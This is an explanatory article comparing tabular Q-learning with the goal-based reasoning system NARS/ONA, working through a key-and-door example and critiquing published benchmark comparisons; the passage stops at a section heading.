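# Encoding reward as beliefs and goals in symbolic and hybrid reinforcement learners

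## What is the difference between maximising a reward and pursuing a goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Researchers have used it to play board and video games, steer stratospheric balloons and design circuits. Symbolic systems, an older approach to artificial intelligence, use statements instead of numbers. A symbolic system stores sentences such as "the key is on the table", takes some condition as its goal, and reasons about which actions would achieve it.

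Some systems combine the two by receiving rewards as a reinforcement learner does, but recording a reward as a belief that something has happened and holding its occurrence as a goal. Others keep the numerical learner and add a readable account of the task, such as a small state machine, a logical formula or a preferred outcome. Translating a numerical reward into a statement can lose or add information, depending on the information in each, and a task with two actions is enough to show most of these changes.

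An agent (a program that acts) is in a room with a key on a table and a locked door. It can take the key or try to open the door. Trying the door without the key changes nothing, but once the agent has the key, trying the door opens it, ends the run and earns a reward of 1. Every other action earns 0. This is a simplified version of the key-to-door task, a standard test that *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses as an example of an early action that is rewarded only much later.

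### Learning from a number

A reinforcement learner meets the task as a Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. The room has two that matter, "no key" and "key in hand", plus an end state in which the door is open. In each state the agent has a set of *actions*, and transition probabilities fix how likely each next state is after each action. A reward function attaches a single number to every pair of state and action, which is why the literature speaks of *scalar reward*. The last ingredient is the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*:

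return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

r₁ is the reward for the present action, r₂ the reward for the next one, and so on. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters. If γ is 1, a reward counts the same however late it comes, and in an endless task the sum can grow without limit. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. This condition restricts the description of the world more than the world itself. Suppose the room's state recorded only that the door is shut. The same action in the same state would then sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, depending on what the agent had done before. No fixed choice of action would work, since an agent that always takes the key never opens the door, and an agent that always tries the door never gets the key. Adding "key in hand" to the state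 restores the Markov property. This repair is easy in a room with one key but much harder when nobody knows which part of the past matters.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is among the simplest algorithms for finding a good policy. In its tabular form it keeps one entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible from then on. After every action the learner changes one entry:

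Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

On the right, Q(s, a) is the old estimate and r is the reward just received. The agent is now in state s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry for that state across all available actions a′, which is the best return the agent can currently expect from there. Multiplying by γ accounts for the one-step delay. So r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the same quantity as Q(s, a), based on one observed reward and the table's existing entries. The bracketed difference between the new and old estimates is the *temporal-difference error*, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference to close. The rule does not use transition probabilities, so the learner does not need to know them. It does need to keep trying every action in every state, so it usually picks a random action some of the time and the action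 with the highest entry otherwise.

Let every entry start at 0 and let α = 1, which is safe here because chance plays no part in the room. Sooner or later the agent stumbles on the right order. When it opens the door with the key in hand, the update gives 0 + 1 × [1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 1. Taking the key a moment earlier earned nothing and led to a state whose entries were still 0, so the entry for taking the key is still 0 as well. On the next attempt that changes: taking the key now leads to a state with an entry of 1, and the update gives 0 + 1 × [0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0] = 0.9. (With α = 0.5 the entry for opening the door would climb through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 on successive attempts, and the entry for the key would follow behind.) Further visits fill in the rest of the table:

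| State | Take the key | Open the door |
|---|---|---|
| No key | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Key in hand | 0.9 | 1 |

Trying the locked door is worth 0.81 because it wastes a step and leaves the agent in the same state, where its best action is worth 0.9. An agent that chooses the highest entry in each row behaves correctly, taking the key first and then opening the door. But the table records only that taking the key is worth 0.9, not that the key opens the door.

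### Sparse reward and the problem of credit

The reward in the room is *binary*, because it has two values, and *sparse*, because it is zero almost everywhere. A reward can be binary without being sparse, such as a reward of 1 for every second that a robot stays upright, or sparse without being binary, such as a game score of 1 to 1,000 points awarded once an hour. A *structured* reward is one whose make-up the learner can inspect, for instance "first the key, then the door" instead of just a 1 at the end. Reinforcement learning normally treats the reward function as a black box. *Reward Machines* (2020) argues that there is little reason to hide the reward function, unlike the transition probabilities, and that a learner with access to the function's specification might find good policies faster.

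Sparse reward makes learning hard in two ways. First, the agent has to find a success, which is the problem of exploration. In the room, an agent acting at random opens the door after four actions on average. If the task took ten steps, with two choices at each and a wrong choice ending the attempt, a random agent would succeed once in 1,024 attempts on average. Second, the agent must work out which of its actions led to the success, which is the problem of *credit assignment*. Pignatelli and colleagues describe this as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They distinguish delay from sparsity, which the literature often conflates. With delay, actions may affect outcomes quite often, but only later, whereas with sparsity hardly any action affects the outcome.

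The Q-learning update shows why delayed rewards make learning harder. In the two-step task, the agent needed one more attempt after its first success before the reward affected the entry for taking the key. If opening the door came ten steps after taking the key, it would need ten more attempts, and the entry for taking the key would settle at 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Most methods speed this up by giving more credit to recent actions. Pignatelli and colleagues see this as a weakness, because the agent's last steps across the room then get more credit than taking the key, whether or not they mattered. They also report that common algorithms struggle to learn from a handful of isolated successes, and that replaying those successes more often helps a good deal. They say it is still unknown how high the success rate must be before a given method starts to converge.

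*SpikeCredit* (2026) still calls sparse reward a fundamental challenge, particularly where control extends over many steps. It proposes to carry traces of earlier events in the changing internal states of artificial spiking neurons until the reward arrives. For a system that reasons about goals, however, sparse reward is the normal condition. In *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, Hammer (2022) observes that the only outcome of interest in such a system is reaching the goal, and that intermediate outcomes matter only so far as they make the goal easier or harder to reach. He adds that a system that has to learn which outcomes do this also faces a form of credit assignment.

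### Reasoning back from the open door

A goal-based system can open the same door without a table of values. It needs *beliefs*, which are statements that it holds about the world, and a *goal*, which is a condition that it tries to make true. Much of the work on turning rewards into goals concerns the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which Pei Wang designed to operate with too little knowledge and computing time. The course notes *Problem Solving and Decision Making* define a goal in NARS as "an event that the system desires to realize". *Operations and Goals* (Wang, Hammer and Johansson, 2022) defines an operation as an event that the system can realise itself. Taking the key is an operation, while "door open" is a goal, so the system has to find operations that lead to it.

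Wang and Hammer (2015), in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, write beliefs about actions in the form (condition, operation) ⇒ consequence. Two of them cover the room:

- (key in hand, open the door) ⇒ door open
- (key on the table, take the key) ⇒ key in hand

The system also believes that the key is on the table. It starts from the goal, "door open", and looks for a belief with that consequence. The first belief in the list fits, but its condition, "key in hand", does not hold. So "key in hand" becomes a *subgoal*, a condition to bring about for the sake of another. The other belief has "key in hand" as its consequence, and its condition, "key on the table", already holds, so the system takes the key. The condition for opening the door now holds, and the system opens the door. An observer could not tell this agent from the trained Q-learner by its behaviour alone.

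Working backwards in this way is an old idea, which *Goal Regression* traces to Aristotle. *Regression Planning*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives an exact rule for it. Let g be the set of conditions that the agent wants to hold, and consider some action as the last one before g. Just before that action, the following must hold:

preconditions of the action ∪ (g − effects of the action)

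That is, the agent needs whatever the action requires, plus every part of g that the action does not achieve. The action must achieve some part of g, and neither its effects nor the new set of conditions may contain a contradiction.

The second test can settle the order of actions. Suppose the door must be open and the key back on the table, and the agent can also put the key down. Opening the door cannot be the last action, because it requires the key to be in hand when it should already be on the table. Putting the key down can come last, provided the door is open and the key is in hand beforehand. The rest of the search runs as before, and the resulting plan is to take the key, open the door and put the key down. The system needs no new trials to find this plan if it already knows what putting down a key does.

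A Q-learner given the new task would have to start again, because every entry in its table is a forecast of reward from opening the door, and those forecasts are wrong once the reward depends on something else. Hammer makes this point about his own comparison of a NARS implementation with Q-learning, in which he kept the objective fixed for fairness. The planner has an advantage because it stores what actions do separately from the goal. But Q-learning with a table is the extreme case among reinforcement learners, and others can make the same separation. Model-based learners estimate the transition probabilities and can recompute their values when the reward function changes. Pignatelli and colleagues also describe value functions that take the goal as an extra input, so that a single network can rate actions for many goals.

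The two models also differ in how much they compute when they act. A trained Q-learner only looks up a row, whereas a planner has to search, and the search can be long when there are many beliefs. A plain planner also stops once its goal holds. If the door swung shut after each opening and every new opening gave another reward of 1, the reward maximiser would keep opening it until the task ended.

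Wang and Hammer argue more generally against reward maximisation. They say that decision theory and reinforcement learning assume a list of available actions at every state, beliefs expressed as probabilities over the next states, a single value function that rates every state, and enough computing power to choose an action. They accept that many problems meet these assumptions, and the key-and-door room is one. Their concern is with general-purpose systems that have conflicting, changing goals and must respond in real time. Their objection about probabilities applies more to the formal model than to Q-learning, whose table contains none. Their objection to a single value function is harder to dismiss, because the Q-learner stores just one number for each state and action.

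The Q-learner has an advantage over the plain planner when outcomes depend on chance. If the room also contains a crowbar that forces the door half the time, Q-learning converges on a value of about 0.82 for picking up the crowbar and 0.9 for picking up the key, so it takes the key. A planner that represents only the conditions and effects of actions finds two plans of equal length and has no basis for choosing between them. Reasoning systems that learn from experience therefore attach a measure of evidence to each belief, and NARS attaches a related measure of desirability to each goal.

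In principle, it is easy to turn a goal into a reward by giving the learner a reward of 1 when the goal is met. The reward hypothesis holds that maximising a sum of scalar rewards captures everything people mean by goals. Turning a reward into a belief and a goal takes more decisions. We can describe any encoding by what information in the reward it keeps, what it discards, and what somebody must supply by hand.

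The Q-table reflects the size of the reward and, through γ, its distance in time, but not the event that produced it, so a reward of 1 for an open door and a reward of 1 for a lit lamp are the same input. For the Q-learner, the designer supplies the reward function, the discount factor and a state description that includes the key. The plain goal specifies the event but not the size of the reward, so the plan would be the same if the reward for opening the door were 5. The Q-learner's policy would also stay the same in this room, but it would change if a second door gave a different reward. For the system with the plain goal, the designer supplies names for the events, the choice of "door open" as the goal and, unless the system can learn them, both beliefs about what the actions do.

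## How does a reasoning system turn a binary reward into a belief and a goal?

Somebody had to give the plain planner its beliefs about the key and the door, but NARS can learn them from the same signal that trains a Q-learner. Most comparisons of the two approaches use OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), an implementation of NARS by Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse.

Hammer passes every observation to both learners so that they have the same information. The Q-learner treats each observation as the current state, while ONA treats it as an *event*, a statement whose truth depends on the time. When the observation is the outcome the task requires, the Q-learner also gets a reward of 1, and ONA gets an event that stands for success. Otherwise, the Q-learner gets a reward of 0 and ONA gets no such event.

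When the success event, G, arrives, ONA gains the belief that G has just happened. The designer separately gives ONA the goal G!, where the exclamation mark makes G something for ONA to bring about. Neither the belief nor the goal contains a reward to add up.

A reward of 0 does not create a belief that G is false. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) explains that in Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), the logic behind NARS, a statement is false only if there is evidence against it, and unknown if there is no evidence. A Q-learner can adjust a Q-table entry after every 0, but ONA needs a separate procedure to register that an expected success has not occurred.

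The designer also chooses the name of G. Hammer uses one generic name for success in all his experiments. In the room, that would be an event "success" that arrives when the door opens, but the designer could equally use the observation "door open". The agent behaves the same either way as long as the task doesn't change. The choice matters when the goal changes, because the name determines what the learned rules are about. For now, G is "door open".

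### Counting evidence

NAL gives each belief a *truth-value*, a pair of numbers that summarises the evidence. Let w⁺ be the amount of evidence for a statement, w⁻ the amount against it, and w their sum. Then:

frequency f = w⁺ / w

confidence c = w / (w + k)

The constant k is usually 1. *NARS as an AGI* explains it as a fixed horizon, where confidence is the amount of evidence so far divided by the total after k more units. A rule that has worked three times out of three and one that has worked 300 times out of 300 both have a frequency of 1, but their confidences are 0.75 and 0.997. Confidence never reaches 1, because later evidence can always change the belief.

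To compare rules, ONA combines the pair into a single number, the *truth expectation*:

e = c (f − ½) + ½

With k = 1 this equals (w⁺ + ½) / (w + 1), the share of positive evidence after adding one imaginary observation that counts half for the statement and half against it. With no evidence, the expectation is 0.5. A rule that has worked in its only trial scores 0.75, and a rule that has worked in 90 trials out of 100 scores about 0.90, so a single success does not outrank a long, mostly successful record. Hammer gives this as the reason for using expectation, and adds that it requires no prior probability distribution. But a Bayesian who starts from a standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, gets exactly the same number. DriftNARS, the implementation behind *DriftScript* (2026), a language for programming NARS agents, still uses expectation to make decisions, as ONA does.

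### A goal as a belief about a desired state

NAL defines the goal G! as the implication G ⇒ D, where D stands for the system's desired state. The *desire-value* of G is the truth-value of this implication, so it has a frequency and a confidence, as a belief does, and needs no separate arithmetic. The lecture notes *Goal and Operation* therefore call it "a derivative of truth-value". *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) goes further and calls desire "a special type of belief". In that account, a belief summarises past experience, while a desire expresses a hope about future experience.

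D is a *virtual* statement. Xu describes it as a device for designing the system, which never appears in the system's memory and from which nothing further follows. It allows the designers to obtain rules for goals from rules for beliefs. Ordinary deduction takes two implications with a shared middle term and joins them (the sign ⊢ means "from these, derive"):

{X ⇒ G, G ⇒ D} ⊢ X ⇒ D

By the definition of a goal, the second premise is G! and the conclusion is X!. So the same inference can be written:

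{X ⇒ G, G!} ⊢ X!

If X leads to G and G is a goal, X becomes a goal as well. Its desire-value comes from the formula for deduction, which combines the two premises as follows:

f = f₁ f₂

c = f₁ f₂ c₁ c₂

Xu points out that Wang's book on NAL does not specify the desire-value formula for each goal rule, and that some earlier practice multiplied only the confidences, c = c₁c₂. This older formula agrees with deduction when both frequencies are 1. If the combined frequency and the product of the confidences are both 0.8, the older formula gives an expectation of 0.74 and deduction gives 0.69, so deduction discounts unreliable rules more. Xu prefers deduction because it follows from the definition of a goal, and Hammer's account of ONA already uses it.

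A desire has the same form as a belief, but it isn't based on the same kind of evidence. The system learns that taking the key leads to having the key by observing it happen. It never observes D, so it cannot learn from observation that an open door leads to D. Instead, the designer supplies the desire-value of the original goal, which further goals can modify. The reward event only adds to the system's beliefs about how to open the door.

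Wang and colleagues also measure how far a goal has been achieved. They take the difference between the expectation of the goal's desire-value and the expectation of the matching belief, and describe the result as the extent to which the desired statement is already realised. The printed formula gives 0 when the two match exactly, so their description fits one minus the difference. Either way, achievement is a matter of degree, even though the initial reward was binary.

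### Learning what leads to the goal

ONA starts with a goal but no rules. It tries operations at random, which its designers call *motor babbling*. According to its source code (OpenNARS, 2020), ONA adds each operation it carries out to its own input as an event. A successful run in the room therefore produces a stream of events: key on the table, take the key, key in hand, open the door, door open.

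A sliding window holds the most recent events. From these ONA builds pairs such as (key in hand, open the door) and links each pair to an event that comes after it. The inference is called *induction*. If A is the earlier event or pair and B the later event, the new rule A ⇒ B has the truth-value:

f = f_B

c = f_A c_A c_B / (f_A c_A c_B + 1)

The product f_A c_A c_B is the amount of evidence this one observation provides. It cannot exceed 1, so a single observation cannot give a rule a confidence above 0.5, as *A General Theory of Intelligence* also states. If A and B both have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, the observation provides 0.81 units of evidence and the rule's confidence is 0.45.

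Older events count for less. Before the inference, ONA multiplies the confidence of the earlier event by β^Δt, where Δt is the time between the two events and β is a constant below 1. NARS researchers call this *projection*. When the same rule comes up again, *revision* adds the new evidence to the old:

w⁺ = w₁⁺ + w₂⁺

w⁻ = w₁⁻ + w₂⁻

ONA also stores the average delay between A and B, so it can calculate when A has to happen for B to happen on time.

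Projection and revision together handle credit assignment. In *'OpenNARS for Applications'*, Hammer and Lofthouse compare them with eligibility traces, which reinforcement learners use to mark each recent action, letting the mark fade until a reward arrives. An important difference, in their view, is that a reinforcement learner assigns credit only for the reward, whereas NARS does so for every event it can predict. In the room, ONA can learn that taking the key leads to having the key before it has ever opened the door. The tabular Q-learner learns nothing from those early attempts, because all its entries stay at 0 until the first success.

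Revision also determines how fast a belief changes. Each new observation moves the frequency in proportion to its share of the new total evidence. If all observations weigh the same, the second counts for a half and the hundredth for a hundredth. Hammer and Lofthouse contrast this with reinforcement learning, where the designer sets the learning rate and often lowers it on a schedule, even for states that the agent has hardly visited. A Q-learner can avoid that problem by keeping a count for each entry. If evidence adds up without limit, however, it takes 100 equally weighted failures to bring the frequency down to a half after 100 successes. Hammer objects to falling learning rates in systems that must keep adapting at the same speed, but revision also lowers the rate unless something limits the total evidence.

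### Learning from what does not happen

Learning from everything within a window also produces false rules. Suppose the agent tries the locked door and then takes the key. "Key in hand" now follows the pair (key on the table, open the door), so ONA gains some evidence that trying the door produces the key. Projection weakens this evidence slightly, but the rule can be refuted only when the agent tries the door again and doesn't get the key.

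It is hard to tell when a prediction has failed. If the key has not appeared after one step, it may still appear after five, so any deadline could be wrong. Hammer and Lofthouse solve this with what they call the *assumption of failure*. As soon as the first part of a rule occurs, ONA adds a little evidence against the rule. If the predicted event then occurs, induction adds a larger amount in favour. Hammer says the negative evidence should be small enough that a success still raises the rule's expectation overall. In the released code, ONA adds the negative evidence only when the rule predicts its outcome strongly enough.

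This avoids the need for a deadline, but a rule's frequency no longer equals its success rate. Suppose each attempt adds 0.04 units against the rule (an assumed figure) and each success adds 0.81 units in favour. A rule that always works settles at a frequency of 0.81/0.85, or about 0.95, and a rule that works half the time settles at about 0.91. The frequencies rank the two rules correctly but differ by only about 0.04, while the success rates differ by 0.5.

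If successes and failures weighed the same, the rule for the crowbar that forces the door half the time would have a frequency of 0.5. Its expectation would then be 0.5 however often the agent had used it, the same as for a rule with no evidence. The assumption of failure makes ONA more likely to use the crowbar, which is useful if there is no key, but it also makes the crowbar look almost as dependable as the key.

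### From the goal to an action

ONA stores its rules under the outcome that they predict. When it processes a goal G, it works through the following steps:

1. It collects the stored rules of the form (X, op) ⇒ G, where X is a condition and op an operation.
2. For each rule, it deduces a desire-value for the pair (X, op) from the goal and the rule. It then deduces a desire-value for op alone from the pair and the current belief about X.
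3. It converts the desire-values of the operations into expectations and selects the highest. If this exceeds a fixed *decision threshold*, ONA carries out the operation.
4. If no operation exceeds the threshold, every X becomes a subgoal, and the process can start again from there.

ONA searches backward as the planner does, but it also measures the evidence at each step. If ONA has no evidence that X holds, the confidence of X is 0 and the expectation for op is 0.5. The threshold must therefore be above 0.5, or ONA would act on rules whose conditions it has never observed.

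ONA keeps subgoals in a queue of fixed size and processes those with the highest priority first. A subgoal's priority is the expectation of its desire-value multiplied by the priority of its parent goal. The designer's goals start at 1. Priority falls with each layer of subgoals, so ONA tends to examine short plans before long ones. When the queue is full, the item with the lowest priority drops out. This limits the work per step, but ONA can miss a plan even if it has learned all the rules for it. OpenNARS 3.1.0 instead picks items at random with a bias towards high priority, because Wang and colleagues think a strict queue often leaves low-priority items unprocessed.

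Goals lose priority over time unless new input renews them, so a designer who wants a lasting goal has to keep entering it. A Q-learner doesn't need this because its objective is built into its reward function.

ONA does nothing when no operation passes the threshold and motor babbling does not trigger one. Xu contrasts this with a standard reinforcement learner, which takes the action with the highest expected return even if all the returns are poor, and can wait only if waiting is one of its actions. Hammer therefore had to add a "nothing" action for the Q-learner in his comparison.

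ONA does less motor babbling as it learns. In the released code, it picks a random operation with a fixed probability, but overrides that choice if its best rule already predicts the goal strongly enough. Hammer prefers this to reducing exploration on a schedule, because exploration then depends on what the system has learned rather than how long it has been running. The drawback is that ONA may stop exploring too early. If it found the crowbar first and came to rely on it, it would have fewer chances to discover the key.

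### The room in numbers

To see how these formulas fit together, suppose ONA has observed each of the two rules succeed three times. Every observation has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, and so does the goal "door open". This example treats each pair of condition and operation as a single event and leaves out projection and negative evidence.

Each observation provides 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 units of evidence, so three provide 2.43. The confidence of each rule is 2.43/3.43, or about 0.71.

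At the start of a run the key is on the table. The only rule that leads to "door open" requires the key in hand, which does not hold, so opening the door scores 0.5. With an assumed threshold of 0.6, ONA does not act. It makes "key in hand" a subgoal with a confidence of 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64. The rule for taking the key leads to this subgoal, and its condition holds. The confidence for taking the key is the product of the subgoal's confidence, the rule's confidence and the confidence that the key is on the table:

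0.64 × 0.71 × 0.9 = 0.41

All the frequencies are 1, so the expectation is 0.41 × ½ + ½, or about 0.70. ONA takes the key.

"Key in hand" now arrives as an event, and ONA processes the goal "door open" again. This time one rule is enough. The confidence for opening the door is 0.9 × 0.71 × 0.9 = 0.57, which gives an expectation of about 0.79, and ONA opens the door.

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of evidence:

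| Successful observations of each rule | Confidence of each rule | Expectation for taking the key | Expectation for opening the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

After one success with each rule, ONA would open the door if it had the key, but taking the key would score only 0.58, which is below the threshold. If ONA had instead picked up the key ten times before it first opened the door, the extra evidence would raise the score for taking the key to 0.66 on the next attempt. The Q-learner in the same position would still have an entry of 0 for taking the key, and would raise it only after taking the key once more.

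Xu calculates confidence values for a similar chain in a system that can press a button for food when a light is on. The goal "food" has a confidence of 0.9, the rule 0.99 and the observation of the light 0.9, so pressing the button gets a confidence of 0.80. In a small demonstration, his system tried random actions for 80 cycles. It then used the rule it had learned to press the button, and kept getting food.

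### Lost confidence and discounting

In both learners, the action further from the goal scores lower. The Q-learner's entries are 0.9 for taking the key and 1 for opening the door, because each step of delay multiplies the value by γ. In ONA, each additional rule in the plan multiplies the confidence by that rule's own confidence. The second column of the table therefore acts as the discount factor.

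The Q-learner's discount factor γ stays fixed during learning, but ONA's factor rises from 0.45 after one observation to 0.99 after a hundred. A plan with ten rules scores 0.51 if each rule has three observations behind it and 0.86 if each has a hundred. ONA's loss of confidence represents doubt about whether the plan will work, rather than a preference for early reward like the Q-learner's discount.

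Delay slows ONA's learning but does not permanently lower the score, whereas the Q-learner's discount is permanent. Suppose that the door opens ten steps after the agent uses the key, and let β be 0.9. Each success then provides 0.28 units of evidence, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. ONA needs about nine successes to reach the confidence that three gave it before, provided that the window is long enough to hold both events.

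As a result, a well-tested slow route and a well-tested fast route score almost the same in ONA. The queue still favours plans with fewer rules, but it doesn't penalise a single rule for having a long delay. If speed matters, the designer has to express it in some other way.

The loss disappears only if the rules have a frequency of 1, which the assumption of failure prevents. With the 0.04 units of negative evidence assumed earlier, even perfectly reliable rules stay at a frequency of 0.95. Deduction multiplies the frequencies into the conclusion's confidence as well as its frequency, so the shortfall grows quickly along a chain. With unlimited evidence, opening the door would score 0.83 and taking the key 0.76, and the first step of a ten-rule plan would score barely more than 0.50. A smaller assumed amount of negative evidence would lower the scores less, but long plans in ONA would still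 be sensitive to small imperfections in their rules, even with more experience.

### Keeping the rules when the goal changes

Suppose the room also has a lamp that lights when a switch is pressed, and the agent pressed the switch three times while exploring. The Q-learner got no reward for this, so its table gives pressing the switch the same value as another wasted step, trying the locked door. ONA formed the rule (switch within reach, press the switch) ⇒ lamp lit, although it had not been given the goal of lighting the lamp.

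Now the designer replaces the goal "door open" with "lamp lit". ONA looks up the rules stored under "lamp lit" and calculates the desire-value of pressing the switch, whose expectation is 0.79, the same as when the goal was "door open". ONA can act at once, whereas the Q-learner has to start learning again.

The same thing happens if the new goal is "key in hand". Taking the key scored 0.70 as a step towards the door, but scores 0.79 as a direct route to the new goal. Like the plain planner, ONA keeps its rules separate from the goal, so a new goal changes the desire-values but not the rules. Hammer and Lofthouse describe a related kind of reuse, in which ONA observed a user activate two switches and then activated a third on its own.

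This advantage is limited to what the agent has experienced. If ONA had never pressed the switch, it would have learned no more about the lamp than the Q-learner. ONA also keeps a limited number of rules for each outcome and discards the weakest, so it can lose a rule that is needed later. Once it has a reliable way to open the door, it explores less and has fewer chances to learn what else its actions can do in the room.

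The name of the success event matters here too. Suppose the designer had used the generic event "success", and moved it from the door to the lamp without changing the goal. ONA's rule (key in hand, open the door) ⇒ success would now be false, and ONA would have to unlearn it through failed predictions, much as the Q-learner has to revise its table. Only the rules about other events, such as how to get the key, would remain valid. If the reward is encoded as "door open", ONA keeps all its rules, but the designer has to enter a new goal, because opening the door still achieves the old one.

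## Does a goal-based reasoner learn as well as Q-learning?

ONA can reuse its rules for a new goal, but this helps little if it learns the original task much more slowly than a Q-learner. Researchers have compared the two on small games, standard control tasks and a balancing task whose controls reverse partway through. ONA roughly matches a tabular Q-learner on most of the small games. When one method does clearly better, the difference often comes more from how much of the reward each learner received, or from the Q-learner's settings, than from the use of goals.

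### Three small games

Hammer ran ONA and a tabular Q-learner ten times each on simplified versions of Space Invaders and Pong, and on a task in which a robot collects food in a grid with walls. Each run lasted 10,000 steps. Both learners received the same observations and an equivalent signal for each success.

The observations were coarse. In Space Invaders, each learner saw only whether the enemy was to the left, to the right or straight ahead. It could move left, move right, shoot or do nothing, so the whole Q-table had 12 entries. In Pong, the learner saw whether the ball was to the left of the bat, to the right or in line with it. The robot could detect food or a wall within ten cells, but not how far away it was. Hammer reports these scores at the end of training:

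| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Hits as a share of shots | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong | Hits as a share of hits and misses | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without the stop action | Hits as a share of hits and misses | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid robot | Pieces of food collected | 91 | 87 |

Ten runs are too few to distinguish 0.86 from 0.85, and Hammer treats the two methods as equal everywhere except in full Pong. He adds that ONA's learning speed varied less between runs in Space Invaders. For the grid robot, he writes that Q-learning finished slightly ahead, but his table shows ONA ahead.

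### The stop action in Pong

In Pong, the "left" and "right" actions start the bat moving, and it keeps moving until another command changes its course or "stop" halts it. Suppose the ball is in line with the bat and the agent does nothing. If the bat is at rest, it stays in line with the ball, but if the agent's last command was "left", the bat moves away. The observation and action are the same in both cases but the results differ, so the Markov property fails, for the same reason that it failed in the key-and-door room when the state left out the key.

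The Q-learner never learned to use "stop", whereas ONA learned it in seven of its ten runs. Hammer looked at ONA's rules and found that moving left when the ball was to the left only sometimes led to a hit, but reliably brought the ball into line. Stopping once the ball was in line reliably led to a hit. ONA could therefore reach the goal through a subgoal.

To check that the stop action was the cause, Hammer removed it, and the two methods then scored almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.97. He takes this as confirmation that the broken Markov property had held the Q-learner back. But an agent in the full game can always ignore "stop" and play as it would in the simplified one. A Q-learner that had only failed to learn the action should therefore have scored close to 0.97, apart from occasional accidental stops while exploring. ONA also did worse with the extra action. Even if its three unsuccessful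 runs scored only 0.61, like the Q-learner, the other seven averaged about 0.88.

Removing "stop" did not restore the Markov property either. Hammer left the rest of the game unchanged, so the effect of doing nothing still depended on the previous command. A more direct test would keep "stop" and add the bat's direction to the observation, which would raise the number of states from three to nine. Space Invaders also breaks the Markov property, because whether a step left lines up the shot depends on a distance the learner cannot see. The two methods tied in Space Invaders, so Hammer's conclusion that ONA does better whenever the property fails is too broad.

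The Q-learner's settings are another possible explanation. Hammer used a discount factor of 0.1 in all three tasks, so a reward lost nine-tenths of its value with each step of delay. His Q-learner also had eligibility traces, which pass credit back to earlier actions, but each trace shrank to 8% of its size at every step, so an action two steps before a hit received less than 1% of the credit. ONA's window, by contrast, held the last 20 events.

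A low discount factor does no harm in a task without chance. In the key-and-door room, γ = 0.1 would give taking the key a value of 0.1 and trying the locked door a value of 0.01, so the agent would still take the key. But in Pong, the same observation and action can lead to a hit or a miss, and this variation can easily hide the small value of a well-timed stop several steps before the ball arrives. Hammer reports no runs with a higher γ, so we cannot separate the effect of the hidden movement from that of the short horizon in his experiment.

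Exploration may also have lowered the Q-learner's scores, since some of its misses may have come from random actions rather than a poor policy. Hammer set its rate of random actions to 0.2 in Pong and 0.3 in the other tasks, and lists no decay. ONA had the same rate of motor babbling but reduces it as its rules improve.

### Seven tasks and two versions of the reward

Beikmohammadi and Magnusson (2023) ran a broader test in *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, using seven tasks from OpenAI Gym, a library of standard reinforcement learning environments. They ran each method ten times for 100,000 steps. Four of the tasks are versions of FrozenLake, in which the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. The grid is either 4 × 4 or 8 × 8, and the ice is either slippery or not.

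When ONA recommended no action, Beikmohammadi and Magnusson picked one at random, whereas Hammer had given the Q-learner an extra "nothing" action. Picking at random leaves the tasks unchanged, but it also makes ONA explore whenever it has no plan.

The Q-learner received the full reward from each environment, while ONA received a single event, and only when it completed the task. *NARS vs. Reinforcement learning* (Beikmohammadi, 2022), an earlier version of the study with one run per method, lists the rewards. The table shows them beside the results of the ten-run study.

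| Task | Reward for the Q-learner | Better learner |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | −1 per step, −100 for stepping off the cliff | Q-learning |
| Taxi | −1 per step, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, +20 for delivering the passenger | Q-learning |
| FlappyBird | +1 for each step the bird survives | Q-learning |
| FrozenLake, four versions | +1 at the goal, otherwise 0 | ONA |

ONA did better than Q-learning where a single event could represent the whole reward, and worse where the event left part of it out. In CliffWalking, the Q-learner loses 100 points when it falls, while ONA is only returned to the start, and nothing in its input marks the cliff as bad. One of the study's two measures was the reward itself, so ONA's score included penalties that it had never received. FlappyBird has no obvious end other than a crash, so it is unclear what event could have indicated to ONA that it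 was playing well.

The results on these three tasks therefore show how ONA's performance suffers when a rich reward is reduced to a completion event. They do not show how ONA would perform if it could represent penalties, which Xu examines in four small test cases. The FrozenLake tasks are a fairer comparison because their completion event and reward contain the same information, but all four are versions of one game.

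In FlappyBird, the two learners also received different observations. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson gave ONA the bird's horizontal and vertical distances from the next gap as a pair, such as "138_-4", but gave the Q-learner the sum of their absolute values, in this case 142. The sum omits whether the bird is above or below the gap, and many positions share the same total. The Q-learner still did better. Merging positions may even have helped it, since each state came up more often, whereas ONA had to gather separate evidence for every pair.

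### Can a tuned Q-learner cross the slippery lake?

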